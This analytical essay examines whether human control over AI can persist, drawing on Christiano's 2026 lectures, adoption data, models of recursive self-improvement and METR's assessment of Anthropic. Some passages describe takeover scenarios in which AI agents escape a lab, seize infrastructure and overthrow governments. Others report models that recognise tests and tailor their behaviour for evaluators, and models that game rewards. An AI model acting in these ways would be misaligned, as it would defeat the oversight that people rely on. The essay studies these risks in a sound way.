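Raemon illustrates the temptation with a video game. In *Factorio*, a crash-landed player must build mines and factories to get home, and the pollution provokes the planet's native creatures. Raemon tried to avoid harming them, and once gave up an oil field in the middle of a colony to search for another. Then creatures near an iron mine began attacking. By then their settlement was tiny compared with the factory, and destroying it would have been easy and very convenient. Raemon held back, but came away with some sympathy for the people who ran empires.

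Raemon acknowledges that a game is poor evidence. The historical cases are better. The United States took land from Native Americans as it spread across the continent, and once its control was secure it gave some back, mostly not very good land. Such cases show that beings with ordinary human morality can treat weaker groups terribly, but not that AI systems would have the same desires.

One commenter thought Raemon's argument didn't need evolution. People committed the colonial crimes, the commenter reasoned, so if AI gives a few people overwhelming power, everyone else is in danger even if AI systems always obey. That future would resemble Aaronson and Barak's AI-Dystopia, which counts as a middle outcome only while someone can still undo it.

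Raemon allows that an early superintelligence might do better than a person raised to be kind, because it could rewrite itself to feel no temptation. The same commenter doubted this, arguing that billionaires can already bind themselves by giving most of their money away, and few do. Raemon replied that AI systems would be much better at changing themselves, and that the harder problem is keeping their successors kind.

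In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about how well AI systems that vastly outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and about how reassuring it is that current models mostly seem nice. Current models behave this way largely because developers train them to and discard versions that misbehave. If Raemon is right, AI systems would eventually be selected for how well they spread instead, so the good behavior of today's models is weak evidence about their distant successors, though better evidence about the next few years.

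### Could anything stop the selection?

Superintelligent systems might see what was happening and agree to stop it. Raemon accepts that this would solve the problem, and quotes a comment by Eli Tyre, who would be moderately surprised if superintelligences never learned to coordinate that well. Tyre worries that they could learn too late, because the early systems must care about people at least a little and must learn to coordinate before many generations of competition wear that care away. Raemon adds that a one-year delay could amount to hundreds or thousands of years of experience for minds running at high speed.

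Coordination of this kind could still lead to a good ending, but it would preserve the middle outcome only if people directed it. Another commenter compared humanity to a family dog, whose owners may love and pamper it but don't ask it whether to move house. This commenter thought it made little difference whether takeoff lasts five months or twenty years, since people would lose control of decisions either way.

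A more hopeful reply is that AI systems may turn out aligned even if developers never find a solution that justifies confidence in them. Raemon's essay doesn't argue against this possibility. Such an outcome could preserve the middle if "aligned" means that the systems follow human instructions and leave the main decisions to people. People would then compete with one another through obedient superintelligences. One commenter worried that this contest would favour the most vicious, and thought it would take an enforceable agreement to stop anyone from secretly building weapons or improving their own AI. If the agreement held, people would share power in a way somewhat like past arrangements, though those without power would depend on the goodwill of those who had it.

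The middle could also survive on Earth if defence became strong enough. A commenter pointed out that if nobody can break into a well-defended region of space, a civilisation that loses the race to settle other stars can still survive at home. People might run their own affairs there indefinitely. Raemon thinks defence may well have the advantage in the near term but doubts it would hold against whoever captured the resources of whole galaxies.

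Raemon wants a permanent safeguard that can detect and stop every outbreak of ruthless self-copying and remain stronger than anything that might emerge. It must also be wise enough to permit strange and valuable developments that nobody has imagined, including some that are inhuman or a bit grabby. Raemon describes such a safeguard as close to godlike and says no one has offered a convincing way to avoid a bad future without it.

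Hanson objects that a power able to prevent all this could also freeze the universe and keep out much that would be worth having. Raemon agrees and thinks this is why the problem is hard. Several commenters fear the remedy more than what it would prevent, and one asks how people could enforce any bargain after giving away all their power. These objections weaken the case for Raemon's remedy, but they don't make the middle more durable. If both the danger and the remedy end human control, the middle is less likely to last.

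In the Future of Life Institute's *How to Avoid Two AI Catastrophes* (2026), Nora Ammann, a specialist at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, discussed how to steer a slow takeoff away from both domination and chaos. Her proposals include secure code, formal guarantees about how systems behave, and AI that helps groups bargain with one another. If many groups could keep one another in check, no single guardian would need the powers that frighten Raemon's critics. This would help the middle last only if people remained among those bargaining.

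Hanson doesn't seem to regard the replacement of humanity by its digital descendants as a tragedy, which puzzles Raemon. One commenter suspected that Hanson doesn't experience this future as a loss because he never thought a very different one was realistic. Another expected the expanding AI systems to be morally valuable in their own right. Both views make the outcome seem less bad, but people still stop making the decisions, so the middle doesn't last.

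An early draft of the essay said that there was no safe muddling through. Raemon conceded in the comments that people might plausibly muddle their way into building perfect safeguards, and added the words about them for that reason. Raemon also admitted to having no plan for lasting safeguards that didn't look like muddling through in some sense. So the essay disputes the belief that small corrections can continue indefinitely without ever solving the central problem, but not Lindblom's method itself.

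### The fast version

In the fast version, change comes too quickly for decades of selection to matter. This version gained a prominent advocate in November 2026, when Paul Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* lists their subjects as alignment, self-improving AI and governance. Christiano helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human feedback, led alignment research at OpenAI, and worked on AI safety for the American government. He had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, but gave his forecasts as a private citizen.

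He opened his first lecture by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and are in control as humans are today, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. He thinks many people would probably die. Even if nobody did, a takeover would more or less end human self-determination, and the middle outcome with it. He puts the three-year risk at about 50% if companies develop AI as fast as they can. He hopes governments will slow them down, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even then.

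In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within twelve months on the current trajectory. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that time closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. If a takeover that soon requires superintelligence, these numbers imply that a superintelligence built without such precautions would have a better than 30% chance of taking over within those twelve months.

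In Toronto, Christiano also gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance to a broader event, in which misaligned AI would, within a year, prevent people from living normally, whether because they were dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the figure. Wilkins thinks Christiano undermines his position by staying on OpenAI's board, but this criticism of his conduct has little bearing on whether the forecast is right.

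Christiano's forecast rests on recursive self-improvement. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), BetaKit's report on the second lecture, records his view that the advances in mathematics in October 2026 surpassed those of the previous decade. He called them an alarming warning shot and asked what would happen if machine learning advanced as suddenly. Machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power, but it attracts far more money and attention. He saw no evidence that progress would slow within four years. Measuring how much AI is already speeding up its own development could greatly strengthen or weaken his forecast.

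Christiano doubts that people could correct mistakes at that speed. Large parts of AI development may soon be extremely hard for humans to follow, so developers would have to use AI systems to evaluate other AI systems. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that models can already recognise tests and adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to want. Good test results would then be weaker evidence of how a system behaves outside tests, even as developers relied on them more.

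*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the scenario Christiano described to Patel. A swarm of AI agents inside a leading company takes control of it and copies itself outside. Billions of highly capable copies take over the internet's infrastructure and then overthrow the American government. Christiano expects that AI systems in such a conflict could recruit human allies and exploit quarrels between people. If a government tried to shut them down, an ordinary citizen might not know whether the trouble came from AI, a technology company or officials abusing their power. The usual democratic way of correcting mistakes, in which people notice a problem and demand action, would work badly.

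Even so, Christiano's figures leave a middle outcome likely for November 2027. They put the chance of superintelligence by then at one in three, and most of the worlds without it would still be recognisable and under human direction. After three years at full speed, however, a takeover alone accounts for about half the probability, so a middle outcome could be at most about 50% likely, and less if the world might leave the middle in other ways.

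These are one expert's judgements, and people who share his worries disagree about how fast this will happen. In "Quickly, There's No Time", Mowshowitz thought it realistic but unlikely that humanity would pass the point of no return in 2027, and he warned against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. He argued that a plan should work whether or not the crucial events come that soon. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI soon surpasses every human expert, at around 20% before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that the gap mattered less than it seemed, because serious preparation is warranted at either probability.

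### Christiano's earlier, slower picture

Christiano used to be better known for a gradual account of how AI could go wrong, *What failure looks like* (2019). Its first half describes a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes society better at pursuing whatever it can measure. In the second half, training produces patterns that seek to expand their own influence, and these eventually dominate a system's behaviour and can cause an abrupt breakdown. He thought rapid progress would make both problems worse, but even a transition lasting several years frightened him.

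Christiano's tone has changed a good deal. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023), he introduced a talk on the subject to fellow researchers as "a little bit on the crazier end". By September 2026 he was publicly warning of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", in a statement quoted in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026).

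Christiano's underlying worries have changed less than his timelines. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the world he now expects as remarkably close to one he might have outlined in 2016, apart from the timing. This makes his change of mind somewhat more informative, since it didn't require a new theory of AI. But his forecast therefore depends heavily on how he interprets a few months of unusually rapid progress. If those months prove to be a temporary burst, much of the reason for the new dates disappears, while the slower dangers remain.

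### What he asks for

Christiano wants companies to slow down now, which he described in Toronto as "not training GPT-7" or other bigger, smarter models until safeguards improve. People could go on using AI in the meantime. He argues that AI might go from moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months, leaving too little time to build a way to stop after the danger is obvious.

Christiano's most specific request is that developers stop improving their training algorithms until they can keep them secret (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the algorithmic work. If a company later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its models or methods and race ahead. The United States would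 then have to choose between continuing work it considered dangerous and stopping while a rival continued. Christiano considers this one of the most likely routes to an extremely bad situation.

He estimates that fixing security would take months, possibly six to twelve. He admits that few people share his view, but thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it.

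A pause of that length wouldn't settle whether the middle can last. Christiano told Patel that better automatic graders and fixes for reward hacks, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted, should help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. The remaining hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion, while people still have enough control to use it.

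## Whether slow adoption slows the whole path

The 2026 adoption figures are a direct test of the second premise of the case for the middle outcome, that deployment in important work takes decades. They are weaker evidence for the first premise, that AI's harms, like its benefits, depend on deployment, because some of what Christiano fears could happen while most offices still work much as they did in 2024.

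### How far AI had spread by late 2026

The main official figure for AI use by U.S. businesses comes from a nationally representative survey that the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share using AI at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and early May 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported that it had reached 25.0% by December 2026. The share was 3.7% in September 2023, but part of the rise since then comes from a change in the survey question. According to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, the bureau at first asked only about AI used to produce goods and services. In November 2025 it began asking about any business function, and the share jumped from about 10% to about 18%.

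Other surveys cover workers or managers. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers employees from a randomly recruited panel, and Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* gives Gallup's figures for a year earlier. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues at Northeastern University surveyed 38,375 adults, including the self-employed, for *AI and Time at Work* (2026). *The state of AI in 2026*, by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) for the consulting firm McKinsey, is based on answers collected in May and June from 1,719 people, many of them senior executives.

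| Who answered | What they reported | 2026 | About a year earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US businesses (Lichtenberg, from Census data) | Using AI in any business function | 25% | 18% |
| US employees (Gallup) | Using AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | 45% |
| US employees (Gallup) | Using it at least a few times a week | 32% | 23% |
| US employees (Gallup) | Using it daily | 16% | 10% |
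| US workers (Lazer and colleagues) | Using AI for work at least monthly | 45% | No figure |
| McKinsey's respondents (Tinkoff and colleagues) | Some effect of AI on their organisation's operating profit | 37% | About the same |

The Census figure is the lowest measure of general use partly because it counts a corner shop and a bank equally. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found that the 18% of firms using AI around the start of the year employed 32% of the workforce. Employees also use AI without their employer deciding to adopt it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of firms with a survey of individuals at the end of 2025, in which about 41% used generative AI for work.

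These numbers are rising fairly quickly. If business use kept growing by seven percentage points a year, it would pass 50% in about 2030. Adoption also appears to have sped up. The Federal Reserve (2026) noted that adoption matched firms' predictions in the first half of 2025, but by December 2026 it was 2.3 points above what they had forecast six months earlier.

Most of this use is still shallow, though. In the Census working paper, 57% of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Gallup asked employees whose organisations had introduced AI whether it had transformed how work gets done there, and only 14% strongly agreed. Lazer and colleagues found that 9% of workers said AI saved them eight or more hours a week, and these workers accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

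McKinsey's respondents reported a similar gap between individuals and companies. Eighty percent said AI had improved their own productivity, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The share reporting a significant benefit, worth at least 5% of operating profit, was also flat, at about 6%. The first share alone would not show whether gains at those companies were growing, because a company counts the same whether AI adds 1% or 10% to its profit.

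National productivity doesn't show a clear effect either. Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average of 2.2% a year that the Bureau estimated in March for the current business cycle. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) uses the same statistics, but its higher figure is one quarter's growth at an annual rate, and quarterly rates vary a lot. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI, which could be real but too small to see in a national average.

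The effect on jobs has also been limited. When the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had changed their total employment in the previous six months, 95.7% reported no change, a slightly higher share than two years earlier. Lichtenberg reports that, according to the bank Goldman Sachs, companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026. This count misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman also estimates that construction jobs exposed to data centres have risen 319,000 above their usual trend since 2022, so building data centres has so far had a larger measurable effect on employment than using AI.

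Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, finds this pattern familiar. His *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) describes adoption as a social process in which information spreads, a few enthusiasts show what is possible, and most people wait until a tool is obviously useful and easy to learn. The 2026 data fit this description well, but they can't show whether people will adopt much more capable systems in the same way.

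### Bottlenecks in software

A bottleneck is the stage that limits the output of a process. Speeding up any other stage mostly lengthens the queue in front of the bottleneck. In software, programmers write code, save it in small bundles called commits, and submit pull requests, which are proposed changes for colleagues to review. Eventually they publish a release that people can use.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, before many people used such tools privately. Using every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, raised developers' commits (saved code changes) by 180%, but raised the number of projects they worked on by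 only 50% and the number of releases they published by only 30%. They also examined four app marketplaces, where new apps generally became more common but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

They blame human bottlenecks later in the process, and estimate how easily AI output can replace human effort at each stage. Their elasticity of substitution, 0.25, means that it replaces human effort poorly. An invented two-stage process shows what this implies. Let *C* be the amount of code and *R* the capacity to review it, both starting at 1, and suppose they matter equally. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

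*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*R*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *C* rises to 2.8 while *R* stays at 1, output grows by only 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. But if AI also doubles the capacity to review, output rises to about 2.3 times its original level. Bottlenecks can therefore slow progress for years and then ease quickly once AI can do the work that people were still doing.

Something like this may have begun at one company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that each engineer should complete twice as many pull requests within a year. The firm put no limit on how much AI its engineers could use. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept rising with experience and approached double in the tenth month. The gain was largest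 in newer projects and barely present in old ones. He, Agarwal and colleagues consider the firm unusually well suited to AI, so other firms would probably gain less.

Each reviewer soon had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Within months, automated review covered more of the code than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which suggests that quality didn't collapse but doesn't show whether anyone at the firm still understood the code as well as before.

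The industry that builds AI shows signs of the same change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI received a formal review from another person. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, to below 30%. AI-written changes overall also received less review, but that gap disappeared once the analysis weighted contributors, so a few prolific people may account for it.

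The bottleneck evidence gives limited reason for hope, because human review slows AI down only while companies insist on it. A company in a hurry can automate the review or do it less carefully. Either choice would speed up adoption and weaken the human control that the middle outcome requires.

### Brakes and delays

Public institutions can slow AI even when a company wants to move faster. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, Fortune reported that month in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. On 11 November, California barred its cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol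 cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept serving city streets.

The freeway ban seems more likely to delay Waymo than to hold it back permanently. California had earlier widened the area where Waymo could operate, and the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that opened the way to new kinds of driverless vehicle while giving officials more power to suspend permits. Waymo's analysis found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers, which should help it regain permission. Regulators can stop an individual company more firmly. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that Cruise, a competitor, lost its permits to deploy cars and to test them without a human operator. The technology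 continued to develop without Cruise. Still, a company may have to win approval again for each new city, type of road and type of vehicle, and these short delays can add up to decades.

School districts have different incentives, since a public school isn't likely to close because a competitor teaches at lower cost. New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest districts in the United States, announced bans on student use of generative AI in September 2026, Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students. A moratorium suggests a delay, but a ban for young children could last as long as parents and teachers want it. This brake on adoption may therefore be stronger than the one on Waymo, but it affects only classrooms, and neither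 restricts what a laboratory may train.

### Superhuman AI before ordinary AI has spread

Slow adoption wouldn't produce a slow path if AI became far more capable before most organisations had adopted the earlier version. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated the timing of both adoption and capability in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026). He gives a 50% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will arrive by 2034. His median estimate is 10 years from that point until AI actually does half of those jobs, and 4 years until it is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields.

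If the starting point is 2034, these medians imply superhuman AI in 2038 and the automation of half of knowledge work in 2044. By 2041, AI would have surpassed the best human scientists three years earlier, but adoption surveys could still look reassuring because people would be doing most office work and firms would still be reorganising around the systems of 2034.

We need more than the medians to estimate how often superhuman AI would come first. Alexander also gives the superhuman gap a 25% chance of being under one year and a 75% chance of being under 10, and the diffusion gap a 25% chance of being under three years. If the gaps are independent, the probability is spread evenly between these points, and either order is equally likely when both gaps exceed 10 years, then superhuman AI comes first about two times in three. That leaves a substantial chance that ordinary AI spreads first,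 even using estimates from someone who expects rapid progress.

Independence is the weakest of these assumptions, because better AI could shorten the diffusion gap. Alexander argues that AI could organise its own adoption. A company that wanted computers had to find specialist software, set up an IT department, hire security experts and train its staff. AI able to do 90% of knowledge work could do nearly all of this itself. A firm could sign a contract one day, and the AI could start connecting itself to the firm's systems the next. It could also plan how to train the remaining staff.

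This argument is strongest where the obstacle is a shortage of skilled labour. The firm that He and colleagues studied needed ten months partly because its developers had to learn to use the tools. A system that taught people or did the whole job would save much of that time. It would help less with unwritten knowledge, or with managers who didn't want their departments reorganised.

Regulation is a harder obstacle. Alexander calls it a very strong argument for a longer gap, and it accounts for nearly all the probability he gives to a gap of more than 10 years. Even a very capable AI system can't grant itself a medical licence. Liability can slow adoption even without a new law, because a hospital or bank that remains responsible for mistakes has a reason to keep a person who can check the work and answer for it. But if AI made far fewer mistakes than people, fear of lawsuits might eventually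 push firms towards using it.

Alexander expects AI to start with jobs that need no government approval, build a record there and then win permission elsewhere. He points out that regulation has delayed even Waymo by only about five years. The November freeway ban makes that estimate less certain, because it showed that approval could be reversed six years after the public launch. His 10-year median is also rough. He starts with the roughly 20 years that personal computers took to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs, then shortens that figure because early AI has spread faster.

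A forecast of a middle outcome for 2035 depends on how long employers take to hand over jobs that AI could already do. Some writers leave out this delay. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that if AI can do everything better than people, and ends up doing every job it does better, it will also take any new jobs it creates. This may be right about the eventual result, but the argument includes no dates.

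### What needs diffusion and what doesn't

Economic growth, large changes in employment and most of AI's benefits depend on diffusion, so AI can make extraordinary progress in research while barely changing daily life. A new medicine, for example, helps patients only after it has been tested, approved, manufactured and prescribed. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) writes that during several weeks off for his wedding, he used AI only for searches and a seating chart. He thinks society is in the first five years of a 50-year process. He also mentions that OpenAI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and wonders what percentage of Americans will care.

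Only a few companies have to adopt AI for it to be used in research inside AI laboratories, and those companies already know the technology better than anyone else. They can test a new system on their own work long before a hospital or insurer buys it. A cyberattack can require even fewer people, as Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in their reply to Thompson. Slow adoption could make such attacks worse if defenders were among those slow to adopt AI.

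The most plausible way for slow adoption to hold back the laboratories too is by reducing their funding. Lichtenberg reports that companies worldwide are investing more than $1 trillion in AI equipment and buildings in 2026, largely because they expect customers to eventually pay for the results. If most firms continued to see no effect on their profits, investors might cut back, leaving researchers with less computing power. McKinsey's survey shows little sign of this yet. About 20% of respondents said that operating costs had constrained their use of AI, but most planned to spend more. Disappointing returns could slow the whole path, but they could also come after the laboratories had built the systems that worry Alexander and Christiano.

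Loss of control depends partly on adoption. Alexander's median for the time between AI that can do 90% of knowledge work and the point of no return is 10 years, the same as his diffusion gap. He thinks reaching that point probably requires either superhuman AI that has spread widely or a much stronger superintelligence that has spread less. Slow adoption could therefore give people more time, because AI that doesn't run factories, power grids or government offices has fewer ways to take over. The main exception is AI persuasive enough to talk people out of stopping it.

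The extra time could also make people complacent. Alexander sees only a 50% chance of a warning shot before the point of no return, meaning a harmful but survivable incident frightening enough to change policy. He is doubtful partly because AI may become superintelligent in a laboratory before anyone lets it control important and dangerous systems. A world that adopted AI cautiously would learn less from accidents with weak systems because it would have fewer of them.

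The adoption data support the second premise of the middle case, though three years of surveys can't show that deployment will take decades. They also give some support to the first premise for growth, jobs and everyday benefits, but not for laboratory research or attacks by a few users. Low adoption in 2026 is therefore good evidence that the economy will still look familiar in 2030, but much weaker evidence that people will still be in control in 2040.

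## Whether AI research by AI can run away

Slow adoption elsewhere does little to slow research inside the AI laboratories, so recursive self-improvement has to be assessed separately. Narayanan made an exception for it in July 2026. The third premise of the middle case is that recursive self-improvement will not remove the outside limits on AI before the chosen date. Whether progress can run away depends on how much research better AI can do and how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

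### The feedback loop as an equation

Researchers usually describe the loop with an equation that economists use to study technological progress:

(d*A*/d*t*) / *A* = *A*⁻ᵇ × *R*ˡ

*A* is the level of AI software, which rises when developers get more out of the same chips, and *R* is research effort. The left side is the growth rate of software. The exponent *l* measures how strongly extra effort raises that rate, and *b* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software advances.

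When people do the research, *R* rises only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it instead, and doubling *A* doubles the research AI can do on the same chips, then *R* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*ˡ⁻ᵇ. That rate increases over time only if *l* is larger than *b*. Writers on the subject use the ratio *r* = *l*/*b*, so the threshold for accelerating progress is *r* = 1.

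Suppose *l* is 1 and the first doubling of software takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

| Value of *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | About 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | A little over 3 years |

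At *r* = 1.2, the next ten doublings take about one more year, and an infinite number of doublings would take about 55 months in total. Software can't become infinitely good, so progress must slow before then. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, therefore also models how far software is from its effective limits. If those limits are distant, progress could be extremely fast before it slowed.

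The three cases are hard to tell apart at first. Two doublings take 11.3 months at *r* = 1.2, 12 months at *r* = 1 and 14.1 months at *r* = 0.7. After a year, a runaway would be only about three weeks ahead of steady growth, well within the error of any existing measure of AI progress.

### Estimates of *r*

History gives a simple way to estimate *r*. If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty, and *r* is the number of times software doubled for each doubling of effort.

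Nobody measures either quantity well. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that AI algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, and another of about six times for modern models. If research effort grew 2.5-fold a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the lower estimate would give an *r* of 1.2 and the higher one almost 2. If effort grew fourfold a year, the lower estimate would give about 0.8, and progress would slow down after full automation.

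Published estimates have the same problem. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) found that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, even without additional chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated *r* separately for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Its article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts a lot of probability on *r* being above 1, but the estimates range from below 1 to above it. The article calls for experiments because it considers the available data on research inputs and outputs very imperfect.

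*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* acknowledges that both Forethought papers rely heavily on the same estimates from 2024. The two papers are therefore not independent checks on each other. One reader of the later paper complained that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five lab employees, and worried that the formal presentation would make the results look better supported than they are. This criticism of the numbers seems fair. The model is still useful for showing what people disagree about, but the evidence for *r* is too weak to rule out either a runaway or a slowdown.

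### When experiments need computing power

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. The simple equation leaves this out and treats research effort as something AI can supply just by thinking. If the supply of chips is fixed, a million additional AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results.

One way to include this is to make research effort depend equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, so that *R* = √(labour × computing power). If AI labour doubles while computing power stays the same, effort rises by only about 41%. The threshold for accelerating progress then rises from *r* = 1 to *r* = 2. In the example with *r* = 1.2, each doubling would take 1.26 times as long as the last, so there would be no runaway.

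Even this version may be too generous, because it assumes that enough labour can always make up for scarce chips. If labour substitutes for experiments as poorly as code substitutes for review in the estimate by Demirer and colleagues, even unlimited AI labour would raise research effort only a little.

Eth and Davidson considered this objection and the months it takes to train a new model from scratch, and concluded that workarounds might still allow a runaway. Better algorithms also let experiments and training runs use less computing power. If every doubling of software halved the computing power needed for a useful experiment, the same chips could run twice as many experiments and the original threshold of *r* = 1 would return. This works best for ideas that researchers can test on small models, and less well for improvements that show their value only at the full size of the newest models,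 because those models keep getting bigger.

Computing power isn't fixed in practice either. Genewein and colleagues note that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Even with a low *r*, progress can stay fast for as long as investors pay for more chips. Progress would then depend on money from outside the laboratories, and slow adoption could eventually restrain it, which wouldn't happen to a loop that ran on software alone.

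### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on whether AI is already accelerating its own development. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

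METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

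Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

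The estimate also depends on models that the public hasn't seen. Adding the latest internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see one large jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. That reading is much harder to defend when the internal models are included.

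METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers at the company told METR they had seen "signs of life", suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

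Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and internal forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public can't see the analysis behind that finding.

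METR also disclosed that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during the project's wider period of contact and declined it, and METR disclosed that too. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Neither fact gives much reason to doubt the headline figure. The redactions matter more, because readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points where the public data are ambiguous.

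In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it called it plausible that the company had passed that mark. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

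### Why a doubled pace is not yet a runaway

A company can double its pace of research and then stay at that pace. If Anthropic did this, it would make as much progress in ten years as it would have made in twenty at its old pace. That would greatly strain any plan for muddling through, but the pace would be steady, and governments and firms could see roughly what was coming. In a runaway, the pace keeps rising because AI keeps adding more research effort than the next improvement requires.

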